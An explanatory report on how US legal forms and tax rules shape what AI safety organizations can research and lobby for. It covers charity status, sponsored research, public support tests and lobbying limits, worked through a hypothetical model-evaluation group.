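# How legal form shapes what AI safety organizations can research and advocate

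## The legal forms and what each one controls

AI safety organizations study the dangers of advanced AI systems or try to reduce them by testing models, doing technical research, funding that work or pressing for laws. In the United States they operate as charities, lobbying nonprofits, projects inside other charities, or various kinds of companies. The legal form affects who may fund the work, how much political activity the group may engage in, what it must publish and who can change its direction. Congress and the states wrote nearly all of these rules without AI in mind, so a group that tests language models for dangerous abilities follows the same rules as a museum or a food bank.

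### State form and tax status

A founder chooses both a form of organization under state law, such as a nonprofit corporation or a limited liability company (LLC), and a federal tax status. People often conflate the two. Each tax status is named after a paragraph of the Internal Revenue Code, such as section 501(c)(3) for charities or section 501(c)(4) for social welfare organizations. In *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls nonprofit status "a state law concept" and warns that it does not automatically confer federal tax exemption.

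A typical charity therefore has both. The Astera Institute's guide for founders describes this as "a Delaware nonprofit corporation with 501(c)3 status". METR, which tests the most advanced AI systems, fits that description. Its *Privacy Notice* (2026) gives its legal name as Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., a 501(c)(3) nonprofit incorporated in Delaware.

Founders usually form a corporation by filing articles of incorporation with a state's secretary of state, and deal separately with the IRS over its federal tax status. To become a charity for tax purposes, the corporation generally applies on Form 1023. The Congressional Research Service, in *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), notes that the short version of that form is only for groups expecting no more than $50,000 a year in receipts, and that exemption generally reaches back to the date of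 formation if the group applies within 27 months. A social welfare organization doesn't have to apply, but it must notify the IRS within 60 days of its formation. If the IRS revokes a charity's exemption, the corporation still exists under state law, but it becomes taxable and its donors lose their deduction.

The term "public benefit corporation" regularly causes confusion because it means a nonprofit in California and a for-profit company in Delaware. Most California charities are public benefit corporations, but people who write about AI developers nearly always use the term in the Delaware sense.

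### The forms in use

A public charity is a 501(c)(3) organization with broad public support or another qualifying basis, such as being a school or a hospital. Donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose any candidate. METR lists varied sources of income, as the category suggests: foundations, pooled funds, individual donors and The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), along with a small contract from the European AI Office. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which is its own policy rather than a tax requirement.

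A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) organization that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. The IRS presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. As the IRS explains in *EO operational requirements*, foundations face extra restrictions because they are less open to public scrutiny. A foundation pays penalty taxes if it distributes too little of its income, makes investments that endanger its purpose or fails to supervise certain grants. Good Ventures, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011, is the example closest to AI safety. According to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*, it distributes grants in partnership with Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

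A social welfare organization, exempt under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying relates to its purpose. The IRS allows lobbying to be its primary activity. It may also do election work, but not as its primary activity. Donors generally can't deduct their gifts, and federal law bars the organization from receiving federal grants and loans if it lobbies, even with its own money. The Coefficient Giving Action Fund, one of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking bodies, is a 501(c)(4). A charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status for excessive lobbying cannot then qualify under 501(c)(4), so founders can't rely on this status as a fallback.

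A fiscally sponsored project has no tax exemption of its own and works under an agreement with an existing charity, the fiscal sponsor. According to Convergence Analysis in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the sponsor receives and holds the money, pays salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the spending is charitable. Sponsorship matters because some grantmakers give only to public charities, as Ashgro notes in *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. Ashgro sponsors AI safety projects, including AI Safety Info, which runs the website aisafety.info. It covers most of the cost of its operations team with a percentage of the projects' income.

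An LLC is a company that runs mainly on an agreement among its owners, called members. The members manage it unless they appoint managers. The agreement isn't filed with the state, so outsiders may never see it. Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants, has a Board of Managers chaired by Tuna. Being an LLC does not determine how the IRS taxes a company. Under the IRS's *Notice 2021-56* (2021), an LLC can be a 501(c)(3) charity if every member is a charity or a government body.

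A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is one. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought the form had little effect on its own and put more weight on a trust that Anthropic added, which can appoint some of its directors.

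A capped-profit company is set up by private agreement, and no statute defines it as a category. Its investors may receive only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that goes to a nonprofit. The best-known example is OpenAI before its 2025 reorganization. When McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote, outsiders invested in a Delaware LLC with capped returns, and a nonprofit's board had final authority over it.

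Groups often combine several legal forms. Coefficient Giving's researchers mostly work for a separate nonprofit and its grant staff work for the LLC, but neither entity makes grants. The money goes out through Good Ventures, the Action Fund, donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction) or a public charity. What "Coefficient Giving" may legally do therefore depends on which entity is acting.

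### Charitable assets stay charitable

Founders of a charity do not own it, and they cannot take its money back. California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* describes a nonprofit public benefit corporation's assets as "irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes". The directors may dissolve the charity, but its remaining assets must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. An organization also cannot qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code if its articles, or the law of its state, would give its assets to members or shareholders when it closes.

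Two other federal rules protect a charity's assets while it operates. *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treats them as distinct. The private inurement rule bars insiders from taking the organization's earnings. The private benefit rule bars gains that are more than incidental to the public purpose and go to particular people or companies, whether or not they are insiders.

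An AI safety group's assets may include test suites, software and data as well as cash. If the founders of a charity later decide they would do better as a company with investors, they can start one, but they cannot simply move the charity's software and reserves into it, because those belong to the charitable purpose. A company that wants to become a charity faces no such bar, since its owners are free to give their property away. Because changing from a charity to a company is much harder than the reverse, founders have good reason to take their time choosing a form.

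State attorneys general enforce the rule, and hardly anyone else can. In California, section 12598 of the Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and the power to bring enforcement actions. The attorney general must also receive notice of any matter involving assets held in charitable trust. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. Outsiders who think a group does not deserve its federal exemption can complain to the IRS, but confidentiality rules prevent the agency from revealing whether it followed up. The Congressional Research Service sees no apparent way to challenge the grant of an exemption in court.

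The attorney general has authority over charitable assets regardless of the holder's tax status. In California, this authority extends to a nonprofit that never obtained tax exemption, an LLC that accepts property for charitable use, and an individual who collects charitable donations. It also covers charities from other states that operate or raise money in California. But about 135,000 charitable organizations were on the California register when the attorney general published the guide, so a small research group will probably hear little from the office unless someone complains or a large transaction comes up.

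### The forms compared

Exempt organizations must show the public their application for exemption, if they filed one, and their last three annual returns, on Form 990 or one of its variants. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains how the disclosure rules for large donors, generally those who give at least $5,000 in a year, vary by legal form. A private foundation reports their names, and the public can read them. A public charity reports the names to the IRS, which withholds them from the public. A social welfare organization reports only the amounts, but it must keep the names in its own records for the IRS to inspect.

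Many groups publish more than they have to. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, names every donor of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*, which lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

In the comparison below, the LLC is an ordinary taxable one.

| Form | Who may fund it | Lobbying | Elections | Public disclosure | Who can replace the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
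| Public charity | Anyone; gifts are deductible | Limited | Nothing for or against a candidate | Application and annual returns, without donors' names | The board, which usually chooses its own successors |
| Private foundation | Usually one person, family or company; gifts are deductible | 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure, and more if the foundation does not correct it | Nothing for or against a candidate | Application and annual returns, with donors' names | The board, usually under a family or small group |
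| Social welfare organization | Anyone; gifts are generally not deductible | Unlimited if related to its purpose | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | Annual returns, and any application, without donors' names | The board, or members if the bylaws give them a vote |
| Fiscally sponsored project | Anyone, through the sponsor; gifts are deductible | Counts toward the sponsor's limit | Nothing for or against a candidate | The sponsor's filings only | Depends on the agreement; the sponsor holds the money |
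| LLC | Owners, lenders and customers; foundations under extra supervision | No limit in tax law | No limit in tax law; election law applies | Little beyond a short state filing | The owners, or whoever the operating agreement names |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, lenders and customers; foundations under extra supervision | No limit in tax law | No limit in tax law; election law applies | No public tax return | Shareholders elect the board, unless the charter gives others a vote |
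| Capped-profit company | Investors, who accept a ceiling on their return | No limit in tax law for the company; the nonprofit above it keeps its own | As for lobbying | The nonprofit's annual returns | The nonprofit's board |

Founders give the last column the least attention, but it may matter most in a dispute. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe nonprofit boards as typically self-perpetuating, without the shareholder votes and lawsuits that place some limits on company boards. Such a board can hold to an unpopular mission, but it can also drift or make bad decisions for years, and nobody outside can vote it out.

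### A running example

A hypothetical US group has 20 staff and a budget of $4 million a year. It tests frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, and publishes its findings. It also wants a law requiring AI developers to disclose safety information. Its budget is ordinary for the field. The AI Policy Institute, a 501(c)(3) that polls Americans about AI, put its base budget for 2026 at $3.87 million. The group's staff is somewhat large for its budget. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time positions.

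The group is awkward to place because it wants two things that the tax code treats differently. Publishing safety tests looks like charitable research. Getting a bill passed is lobbying. The Congressional Research Service offers a rule of thumb: 501(c)(4) status may suit a group whose agenda depends on influencing public opinion or legislation, and most others do better with 501(c)(3) status and deductible gifts. This group is partly each. Its founders have to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

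1. Which kinds of testing count as charitable research, and may the group do them for an AI company?
2. How much of the $4 million may it spend on getting the disclosure law passed?
3. Does it need a second organization for lobbying or election work?
4. Which funders can pay for the testing, and which for the campaign?
5. Should it begin inside a fiscal sponsor while it waits for its own exemption?
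6. Would an LLC or a PBC suit the testing better than a charity?
7. How far should it rely on the unusual governance of the developers whose models it tests?
8. What should it accept, and refuse, in agreements about access and confidentiality?
9. What happens if someone subpoenas its records or threatens its tax status?
10. Would it have more room in Britain or the European Union?

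## What research a charity may do, and for whom

A charity may do research that an AI company pays for, and the company may own the resulting patents. The work must be scientific research rather than ordinary product testing, and it must serve the public, which usually means that the charity publishes the results. The main legal risk for a charity that tests AI models for their developers is that the work will count as ordinary product testing, even if the charity publishes the results.

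### The federal test

Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5), part of the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), sets the test for what research a charity may do. It covers both fundamental and applied research, so a charity may study commercial products. It excludes work "of a type ordinarily carried on as an incident to commercial or industrial operations", such as the ordinary testing or inspection of products.

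Scientific research serves the public interest if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- The charity makes the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae, available to the public on equal terms.
- The charity does the research for the US government, or for a state or local government.
- The research aims to benefit the public. The regulation's examples include looking for a cure for a disease and obtaining scientific information that the charity publishes in any form open to interested readers.

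The government route covers only American governments. Research under a contract with the European AI Office, like METR's, would have to qualify in one of the other two ways.

A group cannot qualify as a scientific charity if it does research only for its own creators and they are not charities themselves. It also cannot qualify if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial part of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not share them. An AI safety group that writes test suites and analysis code can meet the second rule by licensing them to everyone on the same terms.

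The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) explains how soon a charity must publish research that a company has sponsored. The charity in the ruling gave its sponsors the results and all the patent rights. It published most projects during the work or reasonably soon afterwards, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to protect its patents, and the IRS accepted those projects as charitable. For other projects, the charity agreed to keep the results secret or to delay them so that the sponsor could control the timing. The IRS treated those as an unrelated business. The charity must also publish substantially everything about the results that would be useful to interested members of the public, so a patent filing alone is not enough.

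### Why product testing does not count

Drug testing is the closest precedent for AI evaluation. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS denied tax exemption to a nonprofit that ran the clinical trials pharmaceutical companies needed before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let them sell a drug. The companies chose the drugs and supplied all the nonprofit's income, although journals were free to publish the results. The IRS reasoned that clinical trials are a normal part of a drug company's business and that needing highly qualified staff does not change this.

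An AI evaluator's tests may not count as charitable work even if no regulator requires them. In *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978), the IRS considered an organization that certified cargo containers against voluntary federal safety standards. Manufacturers could sell uncertified containers, but ports might delay or refuse them. The IRS concluded that certification mainly served manufacturers and shippers.

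The 1968 and 1976 rulings seem to conflict, since the drug tests could also be published. The IRS addressed this in *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017), a refusal letter to a multiple sclerosis research group. The group argued that its trials met the 1976 ruling because the sponsors published the results. The IRS answered that the ruling applies only to work that already counts as scientific, and that these trials did not. Sponsors had written the protocols and owned the data, and some contracts let them review a manuscript 60 days before anyone else saw it. The group also shared space and staff with a for-profit practice that its medical director owned, so the letter does not show how the IRS would treat a more independent tester.

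According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 0* (2026), courts generally give significant weight to revenue rulings but consider them less binding than regulations or the tax code. An IRS letter to a single taxpayer is not a precedent for others, though its reasoning may be persuasive.

### Four kinds of AI safety work

Applying rulings about drugs and containers to AI means arguing by analogy, and for some kinds of work the analogy is loose.

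Published interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally, is clearly charitable. It resembles the work in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 71-506* (1971), where an engineering society studied basic physical phenomena such as heat flow and air friction. The society gave its findings to the public, had no financial interest in them and ran no commercial tests. Interpretability research funded by a developer would still be charitable as long as the group published on the timetable of the 1976 ruling.

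It is arguable whether a dangerous-capability evaluation commissioned by a developer counts as research or as ordinary commercial testing. Such an evaluation measures whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The developer picks the model, pays for the work and may use the result to justify a release, much as the drug companies did. Developers also run similar tests themselves, which makes the work look like an ordinary step in bringing a model to market. But nobody has settled how to measure these abilities, so an evaluator may be inventing the method as well as applying it, which is much closer to research than running a standard test on another batch of containers.

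Control over the study could decide the matter. UC Davis' *Analogous Rulings Regarding Training and Testing Activities* describes an IRS letter about five studies at a medical college. The college designed and managed the studies, its own staff and graduate students ran them, and the results appeared in scholarly journals. The IRS found the studies central to the college's purposes. An AI evaluator that writes its own test plan, keeps its data and publishes unfavorable findings can make a similar case. One that works through a developer's checklist before a launch looks more like the drug testers. The comparison with the college is limited, because a college can also point to its teaching.

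Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Doing this under a private contract is probably commercial testing rather than research. Even if it counted as research, reporting the results only to the developer would make it an unrelated business under the 1976 ruling. Selling the tools could raise the same problem, because the IRS's *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021) refused exemption to a group whose research software amounted to a substantial commercial activity.

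A charity can arguably withhold hazardous results if it makes that decision itself and publishes the rest. The 1976 ruling rejected secrecy for a sponsor's business reasons, which differ from the reasons for keeping weapon instructions out of circulation. The ruling also calls for information that would be "useful or beneficial to the interested public", and a group could argue that a working attack is not. The group could publish its methods, its overall scores and the severity of its findings but leave out the prompts that produced the dangerous output. The organization in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965) did research under government contracts, and agencies cleared over 90% of the material in its reports for the public. That suggests a charity may withhold a small share of its results, although work for the government already counts as being in the public interest. If almost everything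 is too hazardous to publish, a contract with a federal agency is the safer route. If the developer decides what counts as hazardous, the case for withholding results is doubtful, because the group may be unable to show that safety was the real reason.

### The separate category for safety testing

Section 501(c)(3) also lists "testing for public safety" as an exempt purpose. Congress added it in 1954, after a federal appeals court held that Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested products for safety, was a commercial laboratory. The category suits AI evaluators badly, even though its name seems to describe their work.

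An IRS guide limits the exemption for public safety testing to consumer products, meaning things individuals or households buy for personal use. An organization that tested equipment for pleasure boats qualified, but one that certified containers did not. A public chatbot might count as a consumer product, but a model that only businesses use probably would not. Unreleased models are harder to classify. The IRS held that a drug is not a consumer product until the FDA approves it, but American developers generally need no such approval to release a model.

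The category also makes fundraising harder for a group that relies on donations. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to an organization in it, and a private foundation's grant for this kind of testing is a taxable expenditure. A research charity that evaluates models would usually do better to defend its work as science.

### Private benefit and payments to insiders

Nearly every evaluation helps the developer, if only by finding a flaw that the developer can fix. The law allows this if the benefit is incidental. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), the private benefit must be a necessary by-product of work that helps the public, and it must not be substantial compared with the public benefit. The guide's example is a group that preserved a lake for public recreation, which it couldn't do without also helping the people who owned property on the shore.

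A published evaluation that warns the public about a model fits this reasoning fairly well, but free technical advice to one favored developer fits it badly, because the charity could serve the public without giving that advice. Publishing research doesn't always help. In *Rev. Rul. 69-632* (1969), an industry association's members chose its research projects, and the IRS considered any benefit to the public secondary to theirs. A research body that AI developers founded and steered would face the same objection.

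The ban on insiders taking a charity's earnings is stricter. Insiders include founders, directors, officers and anyone else with real control over the charity's money. They may receive only reasonable pay and fair prices for what they sell to the charity. At a public charity or social welfare organization, an insider who receives more owes a tax of 25% of the excess, plus another 200% of it if they don't correct the transaction in time. A manager who knowingly approved the payment may owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000.

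According to the same guide, any insider gain disqualifies an organization from exemption, but in practice the IRS revokes exemption only when the organization no longer meets the legal requirements overall. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity sells a building to its chief executive's company for less than it is worth. It keeps its exemption because it discovers the problem itself, dismisses the executive and tries to recover the money before the IRS begins an examination.

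In another of the regulation's examples, a charity teaches a program that belongs to its president's company, which sets the fees and takes back any new course materials if the license ends. The charity fails the private benefit rule even if the royalties are reasonable. An AI evaluation charity that runs entirely on its founder's proprietary software, under similar terms, would be in much the same position.

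### Work that is taxable but legal

A charity may, within limits, run a business unrelated to its purpose. If it carries on the business regularly, it pays tax on the income after deducting directly connected costs, under the U.S. Code's *Unrelated business taxable income*. A charity that is a corporation pays the ordinary corporate rate of 21%.

Some research income is exempt from unrelated business income tax. Baylor University's *Research* (2022) lists three exclusions, which cover research for the federal government, research by a college, university or hospital for any client, and research by an organization that mainly does fundamental work and makes the results freely available. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 54-73* (1954) also covers research for state and local governments. An interpretability institute might use the exclusion for fundamental research. An independent evaluator probably could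 not, since most of its work is applied. None of these exclusions covers ordinary commercial testing.

The limit on how much taxable work a charity may do is less certain than the rate. One part of the regulation allows a charity to do research outside its exempt purpose, as long as that research is not its primary purpose. Another part denies exemption if more than an insubstantial share of the charity's activities falls outside its exempt purpose. The IRS used the stricter wording against the multiple sclerosis group and cited a 1945 Supreme Court decision that a single substantial nonexempt purpose defeats exemption. A cautious group would therefore keep taxable work to a small share of its activities.

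| Activity or arrangement | What the rules do |
|---|---|
| Insiders take the charity's earnings | Forbid it, whatever the amount |
| Work gives a company more than incidental private benefit | Forbid it if substantial |
| A scientific charity works only for founders that are not charities | Forbid it |
| Commercial testing, or research that a sponsor keeps secret for business reasons | Tax the profit, and threaten the exemption if the work is substantial |
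| Scientific research that a company sponsors | Require prompt publication, then impose no tax |
| The charity owns patents, code or methods from its research | Require it to share all but an insubstantial part |
| One donor supplies most of the money | Forbid no research, but may turn a public charity into a private foundation |

### The public support test

A charity can lose its public charity status if its money comes from too few people, however good its research is. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two tests, both based on five years of income. A group funded mainly by grants will normally use the test that requires at least a third of its support to come from the public. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test* (2025) lists the support that counts toward that third as government grants, membership fees and contributions from the general public,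 including money that arrives through other publicly supported charities.

In this test, gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the group's total support over the five years, and related donors share one limit. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-100* (1966), issued when the limit was 1%, explains that the limit does not apply to governments or other publicly supported organizations. Their grants count in full unless a donor earmarked the money for the group and passed it through them.

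Suppose a group receives $4 million a year, all in gifts and grants. Its five-year total is $20 million, so the 2% limit is $400,000. One source provides 80% of the money, or $16 million.

| Source of the $16 million | Source of the other $4 million | Counts as public | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One individual | Many donors, each below the limit | $400,000 + $4 million = $4.4 million | 22% | Misses one-third; may qualify on other facts |
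| One individual | Two unrelated individuals giving $2 million each | 3 × $400,000 = $1.2 million | 6% | Fails |
| A publicly supported charity | Many donors, each below the limit | $16 million + $4 million = $20 million | 100% | Passes |

The result would be the same 22% if the donor were a private foundation instead of an individual. So when Coefficient Giving recommends a grant, it matters which entity pays. Money from Good Ventures, a private foundation, is subject to the limit, while money from a public charity generally is not. A group with one large private donor and many small ones can get up to about 68.7% of its support from the large donor and still reach one-third.

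The group at 22% may still qualify as publicly supported. The IRS lets a charity with between 10% and one-third public support make its case from its facts and circumstances, which it must describe in its annual return. According to older IRS training material, these facts should show that the group will attract public support. A group with one patron and no plan to find others would have trouble showing this.

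Under the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes the public support test one year keeps its public charity status through the next, even if it fails the test that year. If it fails two years in a row, it risks becoming a private foundation from the first day of the second year.

### When developers pay $1 million of the $4 million

If AI developers start paying $1 million of the example group's budget, a quarter of its income will depend on the work counting as research.

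Suppose first that the whole $1 million pays for private red-teaming that costs $850,000 to do. The group would owe about $31,000 in tax on the $150,000 profit, which it can afford. But it could lose its exemption, because a quarter of its budget is hard to call insubstantial.

A safer mix would be $700,000 of evaluations that the group publishes and $300,000 of private testing. At the same margin, the private work would earn $45,000, cost about $9,000 in tax, and fall to 7.5% of the budget. The regulation sets no percentage for "insubstantial", but 7.5% is much easier to defend than 25%. If demand for private testing grew, the group could move it into a separate taxable company.

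The $700,000 in fees still has to qualify. The group needs contracts that let it design the tests, keep its data and publish its findings promptly, whatever they are. A developer might get a short period to check drafts for trade secrets, but no veto over the findings. The board should record why each project serves the public and release the test methods on equal terms, except for truly dangerous material. The group should also take work from several developers. The IRS's *Audit Technique Guide* tells examiners to look for scientific groups that do nearly all their projects for one firm, or that share directors, staff or facilities with one. It also tells them to check whether large, recurring donations from a firm are really payments for services, so calling the fees gifts would not settle the matter.

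Finally, the group has to recalculate its public support. The one-third test excludes fees for charitable research from both public support and total support. Suppose that before developers began paying for research, one individual gave $2.5 million a year and small donors gave $1.5 million. Public support was 39.5%, above the one-third threshold. If $1 million of research fees then replaces $1 million of small gifts, public support falls to 18.7% of the remaining $3 million once all five years in the test period follow the new pattern. The other public support test does count such fees, but only up to the greater of $5,000 or 1% of the year's support from each payer. If a single developer paid the $1 million, only $40,000 of it would count. The group would have to find more small donors or win a grant from a public charity. Otherwise it could become a private foundation and owe tax on any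 money it spent lobbying for its disclosure law.

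## How much a charity may lobby

A charity may lobby within limits. If the example group files a short form choosing a rule called the expenditure test, it could spend up to $350,000 of its $4 million a year on getting its disclosure law passed. Much of its other policy work would not count toward that limit, because tax law defines lobbying narrowly.

### What counts as lobbying

eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* is the Treasury regulation that defines lobbying for charities that choose the expenditure test. Direct lobbying means telling legislators or their staff a view on specific legislation. Talking to an official outside the legislature also counts if the official may help shape the legislation and the charity's main purpose is to influence it. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public a view on specific legislation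 and urging it to act.

A charity's newsletter can name a pending bill and recommend that it pass without this counting as lobbying, as long as it doesn't encourage readers to act on the bill. A charity encourages action if it tells readers to contact a legislator, prints a legislator's contact details, or provides a petition or postcard. It also does so if it identifies a legislator who will vote on the bill as opposed, undecided, a member of the relevant committee, or the reader's own representative. An email about the disclosure bill that lists the undecided senators is therefore grassroots lobbying, even if it doesn't ask readers to do anything.

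"Specific legislation" includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet. A charity that praises one state's disclosure law and urges readers in another state to ask their legislators for the same is lobbying, even if no bill exists there. But a group in one of the regulation's examples isn't lobbying when it has the public send legislators coupons supporting "a drug-free America", because people don't widely associate that phrase with any particular bill. A campaign for "safe AI" would presumably be treated the same way, unless the phrase became the popular name of a bill.

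Legislation also covers more than bills. A treaty counts from the moment the President's representative starts negotiating it, so a charity that urges senators to support or oppose an international AI agreement may be lobbying long before the Senate receives a text. The IRS counts votes to confirm people to public office as legislation too. In a ballot initiative, voters count as the legislature, so asking the public to vote for a measure is direct lobbying rather than grassroots lobbying.

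Paid advertising has a stricter rule. The IRS may presume that an ad is grassroots lobbying, even without a call to act, if it appears in the mass media within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill, takes a view on the bill's general subject, and either refers to the bill or encourages people to contact legislators about the subject. The regulation counts television, radio, billboards, and general-circulation newspapers and magazines as mass media, but does not mention websites or social media.

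### The default test and the expenditure test

Unless a charity chooses a different test, the law requires only that lobbying be "no substantial part" of its activities. The IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including the money spent and the time of both paid staff and volunteers. It has never said how much is substantial. According to Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), most tax practitioners consider 3–5% of an organization's overall activities safe. A charity can lose its tax exemption for lobbying too much in a single year. It would then also owe a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who approved the spending knowing it would likely lead to the loss of exemption could owe another 5%.

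The expenditure test, in section 501(h), replaces this judgment with a formula. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* explains that any charity other than a church or a private foundation may choose this test by filing Form 5768. The charity can file at any time during the tax year it wants the test to cover, so a group that starts lobbying in March can still file in December. The choice lasts until the charity revokes it, and the revocation takes effect the following year.

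The formula allows a smaller percentage as the charity gets bigger. If the example group spends its whole $4 million on its exempt purpose, the limit works out as follows.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2.5 million | 5% | $125,000 |
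| Total: $4 million | 8.75% | $350,000 |

The group may spend up to a quarter of its $350,000 total, or $87,500, on grassroots lobbying. It may spend the full $350,000 on direct lobbying if it does no grassroots lobbying.

Not all of a charity's spending counts toward the formula. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* lists the exclusions as investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs. If the group spent $255,000 of its budget on an unrelated business, such as private product testing for AI developers, its limit would fall by $12,750, to $337,250.

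The group's budget averages $200,000 for each of its 20 staff, including overheads, so $350,000 would pay for fewer than two full-time lobbyists. A charity using the test must keep records of its lobbying spending, and Tax Notes' *Records of lobbying and grass roots expenditures* confirms that these include part of employees' pay. A researcher who spends one day a week talking to legislators about the bill therefore uses up part of the limit, even if nobody in the group has "lobbyist" as a job title.

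The lobbying limit stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. That is about 5.9% of its spending. For a charity that spends $50 million a year, the same $1 million is 2%.

A very large charity may therefore be able to lobby more under the vague default test. If its advisers were comfortable with lobbying making up 5% of its activities, a $50 million organization might do $2.5 million worth of lobbying, but it would have no formula to cite if the IRS disagreed. For the example group, 3–5% of the budget is only $120,000 to $200,000, so the expenditure test is clearly better.

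The default test also seems to cover more kinds of speech. The IRS's general description of lobbying includes advocating the adoption or rejection of legislation, with no mention of a call to act. Under that description, the newsletter that only recommends a bill could count as lobbying if the charity never filed the form.

Under the Treasury regulation published on FindLaw, lobbying by unpaid volunteers does not count toward the expenditure limits. A charity could organize hundreds of volunteers to visit their representatives about AI and count only its own costs, such as recruiting and training them. Under the default test, the volunteers' hours would count too.

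### What happens above the limit

A charity that exceeds its overall or grassroots limit in a given year pays a 25% tax on the excess, or on the larger excess if it exceeds both. It loses its exemption only if its total or grassroots lobbying spending over four years is more than 150% of the corresponding limits for those years combined. For the example group, those four-year ceilings are $2.1 million overall and $525,000 for grassroots lobbying.

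This leaves room for one year of heavy lobbying. Suppose the disclosure bill reaches a close vote and the group spends $600,000 on direct lobbying that year. It owes $62,500 in tax, but if it spends $350,000 in each of the other three years, its four-year total is $1.65 million and it keeps its exemption.

The grassroots limit is easier to break by accident. If the group spends $300,000 a year on lobbying, half of it on public campaigns, it stays within its overall limit but owes $15,625 in tax every year for exceeding the grassroots limit. By the end of the fourth year, it has spent $600,000 on grassroots lobbying and loses its exemption. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity loses its exemption by exceeding the grassroots ceiling by $2,500, even though it spent only $470,000 of the $580,000 it was allowed overall.

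A charity that fails the test loses its exemption starting with the next tax year. It can reapply for later years, but it must satisfy the IRS that it will not knowingly fail the test again. A new charity has fewer than four years to average over, because years before it became a charity don't count.

### Policy work that does not count

The lobbying limits do not restrict the four kinds of policy work that matter most to an AI safety group.

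**Nonpartisan analysis.** A report can take a side and still count as nonpartisan under the regulation. It must give the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, and the charity must not send it only to people on one side of the issue. In one of the regulation's examples, a report on pesticides qualifies because it sets out their benefits, harms and costs, even though it concludes that new laws are needed promptly. In another, a "fact sheet" supporting pending pesticide bills fails to qualify because it leaves out the experiments that point the other way.

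An AI risk report could follow the first example by including the evidence that current AI models are less dangerous than its authors fear. It could then endorse the disclosure bill and name undecided senators, but could not tell readers to write to them.

If the group later mails out the report with a request to contact Congress, the money it spent preparing the report in the previous six months can count as grassroots lobbying. A $60,000 report would then take up more than two-thirds of the group's grassroots allowance. The group can avoid this by first giving the report a substantial distribution without the request, for example to universities and newspapers. If the report is one-sided, that first distribution must be at least as wide as the lobbying one.

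**Advice that a committee requests in writing.** The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* gives the conditions for this advice, which also apply to public charities. The request must come in the name of the committee or other government body, not from one of its members, and the answer must be available to every member. The charity may include its opinion of a bill if the committee asked for that opinion or if the opinion relates directly to the advice requested. The advice does not have to be balanced.

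An informal request from a legislator's office does not qualify a charity's reply for the exception. In another of the regulation's examples, a senator's aide reads a charity's editorial and writes to ask for more information. If the charity's reply gives a view on a bill, the reply is lobbying unless another exception applies.

**Comments to agencies.** Tax law does not treat the actions of agencies, courts or the executive branch as legislation. In one example, an organization that sends a state agency a full set of proposed rules a week after the legislature passes a law is not lobbying. So if the disclosure law passed, the group could spend without limit to shape the rules under it. Those rules may largely determine what developers must disclose and in how much detail.

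Persuading a developer to test its models more thoroughly is not lobbying, because a company is not a legislature. Writing a voluntary standard may not be lobbying either, even if the standard later becomes law. The regulation gives the example of an organization that writes a safety code for electrical wiring, which electricians widely use and several states adopt. The organization sometimes lobbies for the code's adoption, but only the costs of that lobbying count as lobbying expenses, because it wrote the code mainly for public safety. A group that wrote an AI safety standard could make a similar argument if developers used the standard. The argument would be much weaker if no developer used it and the group promoted it only to legislators.

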